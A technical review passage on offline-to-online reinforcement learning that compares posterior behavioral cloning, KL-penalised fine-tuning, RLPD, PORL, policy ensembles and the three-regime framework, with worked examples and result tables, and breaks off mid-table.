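Suppose a person chooses among five actions in some state. Four earn 8 and the fifth earns 10, but the person picks the fifth only 1% of the time. The probability that a log of 100 choices in that state contains no example of the best action is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With 300 choices it is about 0.05. But 300 logged transitions are usually spread over many states, so in nearly all of them the log would contain no example of an action picked 1% of the time.

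A policy that copies the logged frequencies gives zero probability to any action missing from the log. Missing the best action barely lowers the average score, from 8.02 for the person being copied to 8 for the policy. But always taking the best action would earn 10, and an agent that practises only with the copied policy never receives a reward of 10.

Real agents usually add some randomness to their actions, but small variations may not be enough to reach a different solution. In *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built a simple task in which a point moves around a wall to a goal. All the logged runs went over the wall, but the shorter route went under it. An agent pre-trained and fine-tuned with implicit Q-learning explored only around the logged route, so it never found the shorter one. *Flow Matching with Injected Noise for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement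 Learning* (2026) describes the same behaviour in a giant maze, where the log mainly contained one successful route.

The range of actions the agent tries can also shrink during fine-tuning. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a narrow policy explores slowly, and that good actions it rarely takes can become even harder to recover as online training continues.

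### Posterior Behavioral Cloning

If a log of 100 choices lacks an action, the person may never take it or may take it 1% of the time. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, train a policy that allows for this uncertainty. They start by treating every possible way the demonstrator might behave as equally likely, then average over those possibilities in proportion to how well each one fits the log. For a state that appears n(s) times, in which the demonstrator took action a n(s, a) times and had A actions to choose from, this gives

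π(a|s) = (n(s, a) + 1) / (n(s) + A).

In the example, the missing action gets a probability of 1/105 after 100 choices. The agent then has a 94% chance of trying it at least once in 300 visits to the state.

Wagenmaker and colleagues want a policy to have a property they call demonstrator action coverage. A policy has it with parameter c if, in every state and at every step, it takes each action at least c times as often as the demonstrator does. When c is low, the agent needs many more attempts to see everything the demonstrator might do. The copied policy in the example has c = 0.

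They proved that plain cloning can rule out good policies whatever the size of the log. For any number of demonstrations T, there is a task where, at least half the time, every policy limited to the copied policy's actions does worse than the demonstrator. The guaranteed shortfall is small, about 1/(20T), or 1/6,000 with 300 demonstrations when each step's reward is at most 1. The shortfall against the best policy can be far larger. In one of a pair of tasks, an agent that learns only by running the copied policy scores at least 0.5 below the best policy on average, however long it practises.

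Occasional random actions are an obvious remedy, but they also do harm in states where the log clearly shows what to do. If a task has 50 steps with five actions each, and any wrong action ruins the attempt, acting at random 1% of the time ruins about a third of attempts. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that an agent can add only very little uniform noise if it has to perform about as well as the copied policy.

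Their own policy is more random in states that appear less often in the log. The theoretical version uses the formula above for a small share of the time, which would be 1/50 in the 50-step task, and otherwise follows the copied policy. If the log contains a state 100 times, always with the same action, this policy takes one of the other four actions there 0.08% of the time. If the log contains the state only twice, that rises to 1.1%. The guarantee on the policy's return is of the same order as for plain cloning, and its coverage parameter is roughly 1/(A + H), where H is the number of steps. No policy with an equally good return can have a coverage parameter much above 1/A in every task.

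Counting doesn't work when states and actions are continuous, so the practical method measures uncertainty by disagreement between networks:

1. Make several versions of the log, each by drawing from it at random with replacement.
2. Train a simple network on each version to predict the demonstrator's action.
3. In each state, measure how much the networks' predictions vary.
4. Train the final policy to copy the logged actions, with random noise of that size added to each action.

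The final policy is a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. It can therefore learn a wide range of actions in one state and a narrow range in another.

Before reinforcement learning, the new policies and the ordinary copies performed about equally well in simulation. The table shows success rates after each policy had practised for 2,000 episodes per task. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a critic on these episodes, then had the policy propose several actions at each step and take the one the critic gave the highest value. "Fixed noise" means adding the same amount of noise in every state.

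| Simulated task | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Fixed noise | Posterior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 20 | 68% | 76% | 81% |
| Move a can | 300 | 77% | 82% | 85% |
| Place a square nut | 300 | 54% | 54% | 57% |
| 16 kitchen tasks | 25 each | 36% | 48% | 63% |

They also fine-tuned policies trained on 5 demonstrations of lifting, 10 of moving the can and 30 of placing the nut. One fine-tuning method uses reinforcement learning to choose the diffusion model's random starting points. With this method, posterior cloning needed about half as much practice as plain cloning to reach 75% success on the first two tasks. It also did much better than plain cloning on the nut task, but that advantage disappeared with 50 demonstrations.

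In a test on a real robot arm, the log contained ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts per task, the plain copy improved from 3 to 5 successes out of 20 on the corn task, and the new policy improved from 7 to 13. On a second task, picking up a banana, the plain copy improved from 2 to 10 and the new policy from 4 to 16. With only 20 attempts each, the final difference between the two policies could be due to chance on the banana task, but chance is a less likely explanation on the corn task.

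A further test suggests that these gains come mainly from the actions the new policy proposes, rather than from the data it collects. On the lifting task, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one policy to collect the practice episodes and another to propose actions afterwards. When the plain copy collected the data and the new policy proposed the actions, the success rate was 83%, about the same as when the new policy did both. When the roles were swapped, the success rate was 29%. So in this case the critic had learned enough from the plain copy's data, but the plain copy offered it too few actions to choose from. The result comes from one task and one fine-tuning method, and it may not hold where the plain copy never reaches the right part of a maze.

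Other recent methods also widen the range of actions during pre-training. *Flow Matching with Injected Noise for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* adds noise as the policy learns to copy the log. *TMRL* (2026) blurs the policy's input by varying amounts, so that a second policy can later increase the blur to get more varied actions. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* pools actions from three policies trained on the same data, and the pooled actions vary much more than those from any one policy.

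### A penalty for leaving the old policy

Many fine-tuning methods penalise the KL divergence between the new policy π and the old policy π₀. In a single state, the agent then chooses its probabilities to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

where both sums run over all actions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, the agent can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. The quantity

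Q(a) − λ log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − λ

must therefore be the same for every action it takes. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by a factor that grows with the action's value. If π₀(a) is zero, π(a) is zero too, however good the action is.

A rare action can rise, but it may not rise far. Suppose the old policy takes the best action, worth 10, 1% of the time and otherwise takes actions worth 8. The critic has learned all of these values correctly. The penalty still determines how often the new policy takes the best action:

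| λ | Probability of the best action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 8.03 |
| 1 | 6.9% | 8.14 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 8.71 |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 9.99 |

More data can't improve these results, because the critic's values are already correct. The agent takes the best action more than half the time only if λ is below about 0.44. Such a weak penalty also gives little protection against overrated actions. If the critic wrongly values another 1% action at 12, then at λ = 0.2 the policy takes that action almost every time.

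One way to avoid this is to replace π₀ with the agent's current policy and solve the problem again, which applies the same factor a second time. At λ = 1, four rounds raise the best action's probability from 1% to 7%, 36%, 80% and then 97%. The agent can also collect new data and correct its critic between rounds, which it can't do if it makes the whole change at once. However, an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero after any number of rounds.

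The formula describes the best possible result of training, but gradient updates may take extremely long to reach it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, proved this for a task with a single decision, using a basic policy-gradient method with exact gradients. In their example, the starting policy picks a best action at least a sixth of the time, but during training that probability falls almost to zero even as the average reward steadily rises. Recovery then takes exponentially many updates. This can happen because the update raises an action's score in proportion to how often the agent already takes it, so a common, fairly good action can crowd out a better but rarer one. A KL penalty towards the starting policy doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the agent to get close to the best reward, and a weak penalty counteracts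 the decline only once the best action has become extremely rare. In their analysis, repeatedly resetting π₀ to the latest policy, as in the calculation above, avoids the problem.

A policy copied from a few demonstrations can also be a bad reference in states outside the log. For continuous actions, such a policy often predicts an average action μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that σ₀ shrank towards zero away from the demonstrations, exactly where the network had the least evidence. The main part of the KL penalty is

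(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

where μ is the new policy's average action. If the two averages differ by 0.5, this term is 0.5 when σ₀ is 0.5, but 50 when σ₀ is 0.05 and 1,250 when σ₀ is 0.01. The penalty then forces the agent towards a guess, and the very large gradients can make training unstable.

Setting a minimum for σ₀ limits the size of the penalty, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards bad actions in unfamiliar states. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similar recorded examples and becomes less certain as a state gets further from them. The penalty is then strong near the demonstrations and weak elsewhere. With this change, their agents did much better than earlier methods on walking and robot-hand tasks. Gaussian processes need a lot of computation for large datasets but little for a few hundred transitions, so this method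 should suit a small log, although that is an inference.

### Copying the agent's own behaviour

Cloning can narrow a policy further if it continues online without the log. Islam and colleagues traced how this happens in agents with a flow policy, a network that turns random noise into an action and can represent several quite different actions for the same state. In one version of the agent, the flow policy proposes a number of actions and the critic picks one. The feedback loop runs as follows:

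1. Early in fine-tuning, the replay buffer contains only a narrow range of recent behaviour.
2. Cloning trains the flow policy to copy that behaviour, so it proposes less varied actions.
3. The agent visits fewer kinds of states, and the new data become even narrower.
4. The critic, trained on these data, gets worse at telling good situations from bad ones, so it also picks worse actions.

Several measurements support this account. The flow policy's error on held-out logged actions jumped within the first 100,000 online steps. The policy's actions varied less within and between states, and the gap between the critic's values for successful and unsuccessful behaviour shrank.

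The fix is to stop cloning and freeze the flow policy when online learning begins, while the critic keeps learning. Islam and colleagues tried stopping the cloning at different points during a million online steps. The table shows final success rates for moving two cubes and for moving a ball with a four-legged robot.

| When cloning stopped | Two cubes | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 85% | 71% |
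| After 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
| After 500,000 steps | 53% | 50% |
| After 800,000 steps | 61% | 51% |
| Never | 40% | 19% |

Making the cloning term ten times weaker or stronger didn't prevent the collapse. Clearing the optimiser's stored averages at the start of fine-tuning didn't prevent it either, so those averages weren't the cause. The fix also worked on two simulated arm tasks with logs of 300 human demonstrations, where the agent did about as well as one that kept the log.

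Freezing failed with a simpler policy that could represent only one cluster of actions per state. This makes sense because the critic can only choose among the actions that the frozen policy proposes. If the policy takes the best action 1% of the time and proposes 32 actions at each step, the best action is among them 28% of the time, but if the policy never takes it, the critic can't pick it. The method therefore keeps whatever variety the log contained but adds none. Islam and colleagues got improvement from low-quality logs, but these were noisy and exploratory, so they contained many different actions. A few hundred transitions from one consistent operator would give the critic much less to choose from.

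### Making the agent explore

*Planning to Go Out-of-Distribution in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (McInroe, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) presents PTGOOD, a method that directs the agent towards actions that the log lacks. PTGOOD uses the log to train a model of the environment and a measure of how unusual a state and action are compared with the log. Before each step, it samples several actions from the current policy, adds a little noise to them and uses the model to predict what would follow. It repeats this for a few steps, adds up how unusual each path is, and takes the first action of the most unusual path. Because every path stays near the current policy, the agent looks for new experience mostly where rewards are already fairly high.

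They compared PTGOOD with ordinary fine-tuning and with an agent that had the logged data in its buffer but was not pre-trained. The table shows average returns after 50,000 online steps.

| Log | Logged transitions | PTGOOD | Ordinary fine-tuning | No pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-replay | 22,000 | 953 | 732 | 778 |
| Walker, random | 50,000 | 959 | 736 | 668 |
| Ant, medium-replay | 102,000 | 5,866 | 4,973 | 4,777 |
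| Humanoid, medium-replay | 206,000 | 15,050 | 11,706 | 10,723 |
| Ant, random | 1,000,000 | 5,624 | 4,663 | 3,703 |

On both walker logs, many of the other agents stopped improving early. Their critics undervalued the states and actions that the better PTGOOD agent reached and overvalued their own. This is direct evidence of lock-in through data collection, because the agents had settled on a policy without learning what the alternatives were worth. But the agent without pre-training scored no better than the fine-tuned one on these logs, allowing for variation between runs, so starting from random weights isn't a reliable cure.

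PTGOOD needs an accurate enough model of the environment, and 300 transitions may not provide one at first. Its planning took about 34 milliseconds per action (340 seconds for 10,000 actions), which is fast enough for a robot that acts ten times a second. The amount of noise matters more, because with too much the agent explored almost at random and its returns fell sharply. McInroe and colleagues had to find the right amount separately for each log. They also chose logs from poor behaviour policies, which leave much to discover, so exploration would probably help less after pre-training on good demonstrations.

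Another approach keeps the old policy but doesn't make the agent follow it. Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, freeze the pre-trained policy and add a new one that learns online. In each state, both policies propose an action, and the agent picks one with probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature). If the Q-values are 5 and 6 and the temperature is 1, it picks the higher-valued action 73% of the time. The new policy can learn actions that the old one never takes, and the old one remains available in states where it does well.

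In the original paper's tests on standard maze and locomotion logs, policy expansion did better overall than fine-tuning the old policy directly. Performance fell clearly when the old policy was also updated or when the critic started from random weights. The extra network adds little overhead, but choosing well between the two policies depends on an accurate critic.

Results elsewhere are much less consistent. In McInroe and colleagues' comparison, policy expansion reached only 541 on the walker's medium-replay log and 83 on its random log. Mark and colleagues found that it beat fine-tuning with implicit Q-learning on one kitchen task, 91 to 48, but scored 0 on two robot-hand tasks where fine-tuning reached 23 and 84. Su and colleagues had also found that it lowered scores except on kitchen tasks.

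A third option is to give the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, but the agent then also learns to pursue the bonus. In the wall task, Mark and colleagues used a bonus of about 5/√n for an action that the agent had taken n times in a state. An action it had taken 25 times still earned a bonus of 1, as much as reaching the goal. The agent did find the route under the wall, but it kept exploring instead of going to the goal. McInroe and colleagues also found that a large bonus made agents lose their pre-trained ability as soon as online learning began.

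Mark and colleagues solve this by using one policy to explore with the bonus and training another for actual use. At the end, they train the second policy from random weights on the log and all the online data, using a pessimistic offline method and only the task's own rewards. In the wall task, this policy found the short route, even though no single run in the data had followed it from start to finish.

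With implicit Q-learning, retraining raised the average score on six robot-hand and kitchen tasks from 67 to 84. On a task where the hand moves an object, the score rose from 23 to 61. With Cal-QL and fewer steps (250,000), the average rose from 66 to 75, but the scores on two of the three kitchen tasks fell.

The method helped most where the log was incomplete. Mark and colleagues cut demonstrations of hammering a nail to their first 20 steps, which showed the hand grasping the hammer but never hitting the nail. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 6, and retraining scored 104. When they removed all transitions near the goal from a large maze log, fine-tuning scored 0 and retraining scored 21. On a simpler maze with missing data, retraining raised the score from 127 to 217. But a plain online algorithm with the log in its buffer and the same kind of bonus reached 233, so neither pre-training nor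 retraining was necessary there.

Two further tests show why retraining works. The new policy did much worse when it trained from random weights, even with the bonus, so the benefit didn't come mainly from replacing a network that had overfitted its early data. When Mark and colleagues used TD3 instead of the pessimistic method on the same data, the values exploded and the policy failed, so the pessimism was also essential.

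Retraining needs no extra interactions, but it adds a second full round of training, and the result can be sensitive to the training settings. The exploring policy also behaves worse than the final one throughout the online phase.

### When staying close to the log is right

Whether to explore depends on how much a failed attempt would lose and how often the agent can use what it learns. Suppose an untried action has a 1% chance of being 2 points better than the usual one, one attempt is enough to find out, and the agent will face the same choice 1,000 more times. Trying the action would then gain about 0.01 × 2 × 1,000 = 20 points on average, before subtracting the loss from a failure. That makes the attempt worthwhile if a failure loses 5 points, but not if it breaks the robot and loses 100.

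Some harms, such as injuring a patient, shouldn't enter such a calculation at all. In those cases, it makes sense to keep the agent close to the logged behaviour and accept that it may miss something better. The same is true if the agent won't learn online. *Flow Matching with Injected Noise for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* notes that offline methods deliberately confine the policy to the data for stability. There is also little reason to explore if the logged behaviour is already nearly optimal.

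However, an agent can stay close to a copied policy while straying from the log. In a state unlike any in the log, the copied policy still outputs an action, and Rudner and colleagues' results show that it may be very confident in that action without any evidence for it. If mistakes are dangerous, a penalty that pulls the agent towards that action gives no real protection. It would be safer for the agent to stop there or hand control back to a person.

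## What should be carried over: the policy, the value estimates or only the data?

An online agent can reuse the logged data, a policy trained on it or a critic trained on it. With only a few hundred logged interactions, the critic is probably the least useful of the three, because it was trained on too few actions to rank them. The choice between the policy and the data depends largely on whether the policy performs better than the logged behaviour.

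### RLPD: keeping only the data

RLPD, the algorithm of Ball and colleagues, has no pre-training stage. It works as follows:

1. Give an actor and ten critics random weights, and put the log in a buffer of its own.
2. Let the actor take one step, and store the new transition in a second buffer.
3. Draw 128 transitions from each buffer, and update the critics on the combined mini-batch of 256.
4. Repeat step 3 until the critics have had 20 updates, then update the actor once and return to step 2.

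On some tasks, Ball and colleagues based each update on the lower of two randomly chosen critics' estimates for the next state, which counteracts the overrating of actions. On others, this made the values too low, so they used one randomly chosen critic.

Half-and-half sampling wasn't enough by itself. When Ball and colleagues added it to soft actor-critic, the critic's values could still diverge. They prevented this with layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a layer to a standard size. Like the normalised features that Hussing and colleagues tested, it stops the earlier layers from inflating the values. If the normalised output of the last hidden layer has a length of at most 1, then

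|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

where w holds the final weights. For final weights of (5, 10), no value can exceed √125, or about 11.2, however unfamiliar the action is. (In practice the normalised output is longer than 1, which multiplies the limit by a constant.) Pessimistic methods push down the values of unlogged actions, but this limit leaves the agent free to try them.

Layer normalisation mattered most when the log was small and narrow. Ball and colleagues cut the logs for three robot-hand tasks to 22 human demonstrations. RLPD still beat earlier methods, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three. If each demonstration lasted 100 steps, the time limit in the pen task, 22 demonstrations would contain about 2,200 transitions.

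On the full benchmark logs, the pre-trained methods started with higher scores, but RLPD matched those scores after roughly 10,000 online steps. Ball and colleagues caution that the locomotion tasks give little reason to use logged data at all, since ordinary online learning solves them fairly quickly.

Results on physical robots are mixed. *SERL* (2024) uses RLPD as its core algorithm, partly because RLPD is simple to debug. But SERL did far worse than AutoSERL in Liu and colleagues' tests.

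### Half of every mini-batch from 300 transitions

With its standard settings, RLPD replays each transition in a 300-transition log about 85,000 times over 10,000 online steps. The critics get 200,000 updates, each with 128 logged transitions, for a total of 25.6 million draws. In a log of a million transitions, each would be drawn only about 26 times.

The table compares this with other ways of replaying the same small log, all with mini-batches of 256. In a shared buffer, every transition, logged or new, has the same chance of being drawn.

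| Sampling method | Updates per step | Draws per logged transition | Average draws per new transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half from the log | 20 | 85,000 | 2,560 |
| Half from the log | 1 | 4,300 | 128 |
| Shared buffer | 20 | 18,000 | 4,600 |
| Shared buffer | 1 | 900 | 230 |

At the standard settings, 750 online steps are enough to replay the log as many times as in Hussing and colleagues' lightest priming test. The agent may still succeed, because half of each mini-batch is new data, which can correct a bad value, and layer normalisation limits how far values can grow. But the critics could memorise the 300 transitions, and nobody seems to have tested RLPD on such a small log.

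A shared buffer reduces the repetition but also makes logged data a smaller share of each mini-batch. After 10,000 steps, a mini-batch would contain only seven or eight logged transitions. If the log holds the only successes so far, the critic will rarely train on them. In Ball and colleagues' pen task with 22 demonstrations, half-and-half sampling improved exploration because it kept rewarded examples in every mini-batch. In the door task, exploration was just as good with a shared buffer, but results varied more between runs.

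The exact share of each mini-batch drawn from the log seems less important. Drawing a quarter slightly improved the final score on the walker's medium log, but made learning slower and less consistent on tasks with rare rewards. For a log of 300 transitions, it would probably be sensible to start with half and reduce the share as new successes arrive, or to make fewer updates per step.

### The policy without the critic

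In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues tested whether a pre-trained policy also needs a pre-trained critic. They used six simulated robot-arm tasks: lifting a block, moving a can, placing a nut on a peg, arranging two cubes, operating drawers and windows, and solving a button puzzle. The logs were small, with 10 demonstrations for three tasks and 40, 50 and 100 for the others. Ten demonstrations of moving the can would come to about 2,100 transitions at the average length in the public dataset.

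For each task, they trained one policy to copy the demonstrations, then fine-tuned it with either a critic pre-trained on the log or one with random weights. Pre-training the critic helped little or not at all, and on several tasks it made learning worse. Where it helped early on, the advantage later disappeared. Raising the update-to-data ratio from 1 to 20 didn't change the conclusion, and neither did switching to RLPD with a copied policy.

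The critic that started with random weights still trained on the log, since half of each online mini-batch came from logged data. The experiment therefore shows that training the critic on the log in advance adds little when it will train on the log anyway. The main fine-tuning algorithm, EXPO, also protects the copied policy from a bad critic. The policy proposes eight actions, a second network makes a small change to each, and the critic picks from the original and edited actions. Even a random critic can therefore only choose actions close to those of the copied policy.

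Dong and colleagues explain the result by a mismatch between two value functions. A critic pre-trained on demonstrations learns what an action is worth if the copied policy acts afterwards. Fine-tuning needs to know what it is worth if a better policy acts afterwards. Suppose a robot can grip an object in two ways:

| Grip | Success if the copied policy continues | Success if the fine-tuned policy continues |
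|---|---|---|
| Around the middle | 60% | 90% |
| By the handle | 40% | 100% |

The pre-trained critic correctly assigns a higher value to the middle than to the handle under the copied policy, but an agent that will improve should learn to use the handle.

To test this explanation, they measured how often a critic scored a fully trained agent's actions above the copied policy's. Even when the copied policy succeeded almost every time, its critic ranked actions somewhat differently from the critics of fully trained agents. The rankings were still fairly close, so the log contained useful information about which actions were good. Three ways of improving the policy offline while pre-training the critic failed to close the gap.

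The critic also had too little variety to learn from. When it trained on the behaviour of a single policy, it gave nearly the same value to every action in a state, so it had learned how good the state was but not which action to take. A log of 300 transitions from one operator would probably have the same effect, since such a log seldom contains two different actions in similar states.

### Several policies instead of one

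Dong and colleagues' remedy, Initialization via Policy Ensemble, collects more varied data by running several policies. It trains additional policies on the same demonstrations, using different random seeds or different parts of the data, so that they generalise differently and make different choices. Each policy then acts in the environment, and their combined experience goes into the replay buffer before fine-tuning starts.

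This improved fine-tuning performance by an average factor of 1.26 over pre-training the critic on the log, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 63% success. Spreading a fixed total number of episodes over more policies generally raised performance, and five additional policies did best. At least part of the gain therefore came from variety rather than extra data.

But the method needs new interactions. The policies collected 20 to 200 episodes per task, two to five times the number of demonstrations. A fair comparison with training from scratch has to count these episodes in the online budget.

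### A new critic without the log

*Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents PORL, which discards both the logged data and the pre-trained critic. PORL runs the frozen policy for 5,000 to 20,000 steps, choosing a random action 10% of the time, and trains ten new critics on the resulting data with 16 updates per step. It then trains the policy as well. Warm-Start RL also begins by running the frozen policy, but it keeps the pre-trained critic and doesn't update it during that stage.

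When Xiao and colleagues skipped the preliminary training, the random critic ruined the policy, and the agent failed completely on hard tasks. This doesn't contradict Dong and colleagues' result, because PORL has no logged data to train the critic on and lets the critic change the actor directly. The occasional random actions helped most when the policy's behaviour was narrow, and made little difference when its training data had covered the task well.

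In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the same halfcheetah policy, which scored 48, with each of four critics. One had been trained on the log with Cal-QL, and the other three came from online agents that scored 12, 42 and 52. The policy improved faster and ended with a higher score with any of the online critics than with the offline one. With the critic from the agent that scored 12, the policy's score dropped at first but later passed the score reached with the offline critic. After 500,000 online steps, the offline critic still undervalued actions outside the log. The online critics had an advantage, however, because they had learned from interactions that the offline critic was not trained on.

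PORL still loses some performance when the actor starts to learn, particularly if the pre-trained policy is weak. Adding a copying term removed this drop but could limit final performance. Xiao and colleagues recommend RLPD instead when the pre-trained policy is very poor. This was the case after pre-training on the smallest kitchen log and on the task where a hand moves an object.

The preliminary stage is long compared with a small log. If the log holds 300 transitions, a stage of 5,000 to 20,000 steps would be 17 to 67 times the size of the log and would take 8 to 33 minutes on a robot that acts ten times a second.

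### Training a new critic briefly on the log

A compromise is to keep the policy and briefly train a new critic on the log before the agent acts. Despite its title, *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach, with 10,000 critic updates that took about 30 seconds and made up only 0.5% of the total training steps.

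On five groups of robot-arm tasks, with logs of 1 million to 100 million transitions, the new critic generally did as well as or better than one trained throughout the offline phase. On the button puzzle, one algorithm reached about 70% success with a new critic and less than 40% with the old one. On three other tasks, with 31,000 to 81,000 transitions from human demonstrations, the two critics usually performed about the same.

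Learning could be unstable if the new critic had no initial training, but the exact number of updates made little difference up to 100,000. That probably wouldn't hold for 300 transitions. With mini-batches of 256, 10,000 updates would replay each one about 8,500 times, more than in Hussing and colleagues' lightest priming test. The procedures differ mainly in what the critic learns from before it starts to influence the actor:

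| Method | Starting policy | Starting critic | Critic's training before the actor learns online |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPD | Random | Random | None |
| Policy ensemble | Copied | Random | New episodes from several copied policies are ready in the buffer |
| PORL | Pre-trained | Random | 5,000 to 20,000 new steps |
| Critic-Free Pretraining | Copied | Random | 10,000 updates on the log |
| Warm-Start RL | Pre-trained | Pre-trained | Full offline training |

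### When a pre-trained critic has helped

A pre-trained critic can still be useful. In Macaluso and colleagues' test with 10,000 transitions, an agent that kept only its pre-trained critic did slightly better than one trained from scratch. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports faster learning across 15 benchmark environments after pre-training both the actor and the critic on expert data. The critic in that algorithm estimates how good a state is and doesn't have to rank actions, so it matters less if the data contains no alternative actions.

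*Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion* (2025) reports a benefit from carrying over internal features but no value estimates. The researchers trained a network to infer a four-legged robot's actions from its movements, then used the network's weights to initialise an actor and a critic. On two climbing tasks, initialising only the critic reduced the time to converge by 1% and 22%, only the actor by 11% and 35%, and both by 16% and 42%. Final performance hardly changed.

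With 7,000 or 70,000 pre-training samples, however, the robot learned more slowly than from random weights. The researchers suspect overfitting. Pre-training on a small log can therefore produce bad starting weights, even when the pre-training task requires no value estimates.

### Does data coverage explain the difference?

Coverage explains part of it. Dong and colleagues got better results when the same number of episodes came from more policies, which is fairly direct evidence that a critic benefits from data on alternative behaviour. *S3AC* (2026) reports a similar effect in language-model reasoning. A critic pre-trained on answers from models of different strengths was more accurate early in online training than one pre-trained only on the starting model's answers. Only 5% of the starting model's very long answers were correct, compared with 62% of a later version's, so the narrower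 data contained few correct ones. The difference in the critics' accuracy shrank as training went on. The two critics were also pre-trained on different amounts of data, so coverage may not explain the whole effect.

Li and Zhang give a theoretical example of how the right coverage can make a critic useful. Their idealised critic has learned the exact value of every logged action from unlimited data and assigns 0 to every other action. If every reward is at least 0.2, each missing action is undervalued by at least 0.2. If the log also contains the best action in every state it covers, the critic still gives that action the highest value, and the agent can detect that the zeros are errors. However, a critic trained on 300 transitions doesn't have exact values even for the logged actions.

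But wide coverage isn't enough. In *Critic-Free Pretraining*, new critics had their clearest advantage with enormous logs, where a lack of data should have been less of a problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the many unsuccessful runs in those logs, which they say led the old critic to predict low returns. They also built a small grid task in which an old critic stayed inaccurate for longer than a new one, but they deliberately made the task's logged values misleading, so the result only illustrates their explanation.

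No experiment here varied coverage while holding the log's size, the algorithm and the later use of the data constant. For a log of a few hundred transitions, the safest inference is that the critic can start with random weights as long as the log remains available and the copied policy has some protection while the critic learns.

### The three-regime framework

In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues offer a rule for choosing between the policy and the data. They compare the pre-trained policy's average return, J(π₀), with the average return in the log, J(π_D), and take the higher as the baseline. If the policy is clearly better (the "superior" regime), fine-tuning should preserve it. If the log is clearly better (the "inferior" regime), the agent should keep training on the log. If they are about equal (the "comparable" regime), either approach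 should work.

The framework defines stability as the lowest score minus the baseline, and plasticity as the highest score minus the lowest. Plasticity here measures improvement in score, rather than anything inside the network. Adding stability and plasticity to the baseline gives the agent's best score. This holds for any learning curve, because the baseline and the lowest score cancel out, so the sum can't predict which method will work.

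Stability can also reflect failures that happened before fine-tuning. Suppose the log averages 60 and the pre-trained policy scores 20, then drops to 5 online and rises to 75. Stability is −55 and plasticity is 70, which gives 60 − 55 + 70 = 75. But 40 points of that 55-point shortfall came from pre-training.

The prediction about which source to preserve is a separate claim that experiments can test. In *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem*, Li, Ni and colleagues combined 21 logs with three pre-training methods to get 63 settings. They then ran six fine-tuning methods ten times in each setting, for a total of 3,780 runs of 500,000 online steps each.

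Two methods preserved the policy, either with a 5,000-step warm-up or by keeping the offline method's penalty. Two others drew half of each mini-batch from the log, and one of these also reset the networks to random weights. In each setting, Li and colleagues compared the better method from each pair:

| Result | Policy clearly better than log | About equal | Log clearly better than policy |
|---|---|---|---|
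| Preserving the policy won | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Using the log won | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The prediction was right in 45 of the 63 settings and the opposite of what happened in 3. In the remaining 15, the rule predicted a clear winner and the results showed none, or the reverse. Always preserving the policy would have been right in only 27 settings, so comparing returns helps. The rule worked well when the policy's return clearly differed from the log's, but it was right in only two of the eight settings where they were about equal.

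The definition of "about equal" also affects the score. Li and colleagues used a margin of 5 points on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. With no margin, 46 predictions were right and 5 were opposite. With a margin of 10 points, 37 were right and 2 were opposite.

The best method can also depend on how long the agent will learn online. The next table shows the average difference between the agent's best score and the baseline, in points. A negative number means the agent never reached the baseline.

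| Method | Policy better, 50,000 steps | Policy better, 500,000 steps | Log better, 50,000 steps | Log better, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 17 | 47 | −46 | −18 |
| Log in half of each mini-batch | 16 | 42 | −40 | 2 |
| Log and reset | −3 | 40 | −42 | 10 |
| Log and offline penalty | 13 | 27 | −37 | −17 |

When the log was better, resetting the networks worked best over the long run, but not over the first 50,000 steps. These are averages, and results differed greatly between tasks. Li, Ni and colleagues also advise against always discarding a weak policy, because it may still help the agent reach rare rewards.

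### Can the rule guide someone with a small log?

The rule requires estimates of both returns, which are hard to make from a small log. If seven of ten logged episodes succeeded, the behaviour policy's true success rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. If the pre-trained policy then succeeds in 10 of 20 test episodes, its rate could be between 27% and 73%. These ranges overlap too much to tell which policy is better, let alone to apply a 5-point margin.

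The critic's value estimates aren't a good substitute for running the policy. When Li and colleagues compared these estimates with the returns in the log, the comparison gave the right prediction in 32 settings and the opposite one in 19. Comparing a cloned policy's score with the log was right in only 26. On tasks with rare rewards, measuring partial progress, such as the distance to the goal, was right in 16 of 27 settings, compared with 21 for the plain return.

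The three logs with the fewest episodes all favoured the data by a wide margin:

| Task | Logged episodes | Success in the log | Pre-trained policies' scores |
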